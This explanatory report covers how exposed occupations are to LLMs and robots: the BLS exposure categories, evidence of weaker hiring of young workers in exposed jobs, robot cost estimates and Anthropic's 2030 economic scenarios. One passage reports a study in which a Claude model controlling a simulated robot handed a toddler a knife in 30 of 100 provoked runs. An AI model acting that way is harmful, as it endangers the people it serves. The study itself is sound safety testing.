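On 27 August 2026 BLS sorted 831 occupations into four categories of relative AI exposure: Low, Moderate, High and Very high. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how BLS combined five sources. Three estimate what AI could do: the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, the earlier scores of Felten and colleagues, and a set that Eisfeldt and colleagues produced by having GPT-3.5 apply the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*. The other two, Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's Copilot score, draw on actual use.

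For each source, BLS ranked occupations by the share of other occupations that scored lower. It then took the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the median across the two usage sources. An algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians.

Motorcycle mechanics, who have one of the most manual jobs, score zero on both the Eloundou et al. and Anthropic measures, so they rank at the very bottom of both. Eisfeldt et al. used the same rubric as Eloundou et al. and probably also put them near the bottom, which would be enough to make the theoretical median very low. The usage median is the average of the Anthropic and Copilot ranks, so it can be no more than half the Copilot rank, which almost certainly means a rating of Low.

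Nordqvist's article on the new categories, *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (2026), similarly reports that plumbers are near the bottom of several exposure rankings. Official projections show growing demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks through 2035. The National Association of Home Builders' *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026) also describes AI's effect on frontline construction work as smaller than in other occupations, at least for now.

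The categories are less reliable for manual jobs that include some desk work. More than half of occupations tie at zero on Anthropic's measure, so a job with any observed exposure ranks above all of them. If a plumber's estimates and invoices gave the job a score of 1%, it would move from the bottom of the ranking to above the middle. A small amount of recorded AI use for paperwork could therefore move a trade from Low to Moderate.

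The five sources are also less independent than they look. The rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* is one of the sources, Eisfeldt and colleagues also use it, and it affects which tasks Anthropic's measure counts. Microsoft's score separately gives physical tasks less weight. If the rubric underrates what AI can do for manual workers, most of the official classification does too.

BLS warns that a Low rating does not mean an occupation is safe from future technology. The five theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and most cover only language models.

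## What the pattern implies for job losses

People use Claude heavily for office work and very little for physical work, but this pattern alone doesn't show that LLMs threaten office workers first and spare manual workers. Heavy use could lead employers to cut office jobs or hire less, or it could simply help office workers get more done. Manual workers who rarely use chatbots could still lose their jobs for other reasons.

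### Who holds the exposed jobs

In Anthropic's March 2026 study, Massenkoff and McCrory compared workers in the top quarter for observed exposure with the 30% who have none. They took the workers' characteristics from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, for the three months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Workers in the exposed group earned 47% more on average than those in the unexposed group and were 16 percentage points more likely to be female. About 17% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. Pay varies widely within the exposed group, though. Customer service representatives and data entry workers are among the most exposed, and both earn much less than programmers.

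### What has happened to office jobs so far

Massenkoff and McCrory then tested whether the gap in unemployment between the two groups had changed since ChatGPT's release. They found a slight rise in the exposed group's relative unemployment, too small to distinguish from zero. Their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, so it would detect a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%. But it could miss a rise of half a point, which would be roughly 200,000 people in a group this large.

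Unemployment figures can also miss young people who never got a first job, because the survey lists no previous occupation for them and some stop looking for work. So the researchers counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Since ChatGPT's release, their rate of starting jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The rate for workers over 25 showed no such fall.

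The 14% figure is barely statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. But the figure is an average that includes the period before 2024, when hiring in exposed and unexposed jobs visibly diverged, so the later fall was probably larger.

Payroll records give stronger evidence of the same pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data through June 2026 from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers, and found no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

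The 19% is a relative figure. If employment among less exposed workers had grown by 10%, employment among exposed workers would have fallen by about 11%. Stronger hiring in manual jobs could therefore widen the gap without any further loss of office jobs.

In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% relative decline in employment. They found the losses mainly in occupations where AI automates work instead of helping people do it, which makes AI a more plausible cause. The result also held when they left out technology firms, so a slump in that industry alone can't explain it.

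Studies of recent graduates seem to disagree. The US Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

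Both results can be true. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons cover recent graduates as a whole, while the Census figures are for the most exposed majors. Part of the fall in earnings also came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, and those graduates still count as employed.

Several of these datasets point to weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, and none shows mass layoffs. That supports the claim that office workers are affected first, but so far the effect is small and falls mostly on people trying to enter these jobs.

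### Why low chatbot use is weak evidence of safety

Low LLM exposure did not protect manual workers from job losses during the pandemic. Unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers than among exposed workers because unexposed workers were more likely to work in person. A low exposure score means only that LLMs are unlikely to take over a job's tasks directly.

Waymo's driverless taxis are an example of automation that cannot appear in Claude's records. In November 2026 they were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). If a full-time driver gives about 100 rides a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers, although some passengers might otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

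Even if driverless cars replaced every taxi driver in the country, transport's share of Claude conversations might not change, because neither riding in a driverless car nor losing a fare to one involves using Claude.

Driverless taxis also show how regulation can slow physical automation. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

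### What robots can already do

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?*, published on 30 September 2026, introduced a robot exposure index to estimate how far physical automation could go. The paper defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, which includes driverless cars as well as factory arms.

Choi (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study, explains that the researchers analysed 19,000 tasks across about 900 occupations. Claude rated whether current robots could do each task in three kinds of setting:

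- a space designed for robots, such as an assembly line
- a fairly orderly workplace that people also use, such as a warehouse
- an unpredictable environment, such as a street.

The researchers weighted the tasks by working time and the number of people in each job. Physical tasks take up 46% of American working time. In at least some settings, robots can do tasks that take up 34% of working time, or about 74% of physical work.

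In *Physical AI*, the investor Palihapitiya (2026) writes that robots could take over about two-thirds of the 34% only in spaces built for them. That leaves roughly 11% of working time that they could take over in ordinary workplaces or outdoors. For the rest, an employer would have to rebuild the workplace as well as buy the robot, which isn't feasible in places such as a customer's attic.

Driving and warehouse jobs rank high on the index, while nursing and general repair rank low because robots can do little of that work even under tightly controlled conditions. So a truck driver and a nurse's aide may both seldom use Claude for their main tasks but face very different risks from robots.

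The workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, roughly the reverse of those most exposed to LLMs. Anthropic estimates that robots or LLMs could affect about 80% of working time. Physical work that current robots can't do makes up at most 12 percentage points of the remaining 20%, so at least 8 points must be other work, probably highly interpersonal work, which Anthropic also considers out of reach.

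### When a robot costs less than a worker

Robots can do most physical work in some setting, but Anthropic found them cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. The translator Nakamura (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* ("Can robots work more cheaply than people?") that the researchers added installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision to the robot's price, then calculated the yearly cost of having a robot do as much work as a person.

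Packers are among the few workers whose jobs robots can already do for less money. Robots can do 97% of packers' tasks, and packers often work in warehouses, where they repeat the same movements all day. Restaurant dishwashers also do repetitive work, but in cramped kitchens full of people and breakable plates. The invented figures below show how the same robot could pay for itself in a warehouse but not in a restaurant.

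| Yearly figures | Packing robot | Dishwashing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and installation, spread over its life | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Maintenance, power and supervision | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Work done | Two people's | Half a person's |
| Robot's cost for one person's work | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of employing one person | $35,000 | $35,000 |

The packing robot works at human speed for two shifts, while the dishwashing robot works at half that speed for one. Doubling the dishwashing robot's speed would cut the cost of doing one person's work to $40,000, but the restaurant would still have to save $5,000 on supervision or other costs to break even.

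Many of the jobs that robots can do best are badly paid, so an employer saves relatively little by automating them. Better-paid physical jobs often combine a task that robots do well with several that they don't. Welding robots have existed for decades, but a welder also positions heavy parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished joint. Choi reports that automating the whole job would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

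Small price cuts would not change much. A 20% fall in robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share only from 0.3% to 0.8%, and reaching 10% would require a fall of about 70%. Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year in the past. At that rate, they would be about 30% of today's level after 40 years (0.97<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.30). Anthropic's 40-year estimate comes from this calculation.

### How reliable the 40-year estimate is

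The ratings are uncertain because, as Nakamura points out, they are estimates, not workplace measurements. The researchers used Claude to judge working hours and costs as well as what robots can do. They sometimes inferred a robot's ability from examples of similar tasks, which is risky because tasks that seem similar, such as folding a towel and folding a fitted sheet, may be very different problems for a robot.

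Public evidence also tends to overstate what robots can do. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid anything the robot can't handle. If such material influenced the ratings, the 34% could be too high. The cost result is less sensitive to moderate errors, since even after a 20% price cut, robots would be competitive for under 1% of work.

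Robot costs may start to fall faster than they have in the past. Anthropic's calculation uses the cost of a unit of work, which better software can lower even if the robot's purchase price never changes. There is good evidence that AI is improving that software quickly.

In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete a set of tasks with a robot dog on its own and got stuck connecting to it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks people completed in the earlier experiment. But programming a robot dog is partly office work, and the researchers stress that LLMs are far from having solved robotics.

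Later tests involved more handling of objects. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* describes a November 2026 experiment in which a two-armed robot ran programs developed with Claude, without live help from the model. It succeeded in 92% of trials across eight tasks. That success rate is impressive in a laboratory but may be too low for a warehouse. At that rate, a robot handling 100 items an hour would need attention about eight times an hour, and supervising it could cancel out much of the saving.

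Homes are harder still, because each one is different. According to Palihapitiya, the robot maker Figure reports that training on videos of people raised the share of tasks its robot fully completed in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. Even after this training, the robot failed to finish almost half of its tasks.

For a robot, understanding a scene can be as hard as moving through it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had recent Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the real-world rate would be lower, but even a much lower rate would be unacceptable in a nursery.

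Many past predictions about household robots proved far too optimistic. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst expected the real market for personal robots to arrive within ten years. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

In Anthropic's fastest scenario, robot costs fall up to four times faster than in the past, and robots become cost-competitive for 10% of work around 2040, which implies an average fall of about 8% a year. The 2026 results make this scenario easier to believe than the 40-year one, which assumes that AI does not speed up robotics. Even in the fastest scenario, it would take more than a decade for robots to undercut people in a tenth of all work, and customers' preferences and regulation could delay adoption further. Drivers and packers are at greater risk because robots are already most capable in their kind of work.

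Anthropic found that over the last 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. For those losses to happen, robots had to be cheaper than people only for enough tasks in particular jobs, not for most physical work.

### Indirect effects on manual workers

LLMs can also change the demand for manual work without doing any of it. Construction workers are needed to build data centers, which house the computers that run AI, although many of those jobs end when construction is finished.

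AI could raise demand for manual work more broadly. In Anthropic's model of the US economy in 2030, the subject of *What will our economic future look like?*, faster design and permitting lead to more building projects, which increases demand for construction workers. The model does not count the extra demand from building data centers. It has three scenarios:

| Scenario | What AI does | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Knowledge workers' pay |
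|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Has about the same impact as the internet | 1.6% higher | Rises or stays roughly flat |
| Substantial | Can do half of knowledge work, but people still do most tasks without it | 8.3% higher | Roughly flat |
| Extreme | Does nearly all knowledge work without help | 32.4% higher | Falls by more than 10% |

Average pay rises in every scenario, mainly because workers outside knowledge work earn more. Their pay rises partly because changing occupations is difficult. A laid-off programmer cannot become an electrician in a few weeks, so electricians remain scarce while demand for them grows.

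As more displaced office workers switch to manual jobs, they will compete with the people already in them. In one of the model's projections, 2.5% of all workers are displaced from knowledge work by 2030. Most of them, 1.8% of all workers, have moved to other occupations by then, increasing the workforce in those occupations by almost 5%. Competition would probably be strongest in jobs that need little training, such as delivery or kitchen work. Licences and apprenticeships would protect electricians and plumbers for longer.

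The model does not follow individual workers, so it cannot show who would bear these losses. Some of the economists who reviewed it also questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink.

Anthropic also left highly capable robots out of all three scenarios. If manual workers' pay rises as the model predicts, employers will have more reason to buy robots, and tasks that robots can now do only at a loss could become worth automating sooner. The 40-year estimate excludes this effect because it holds wages fixed.
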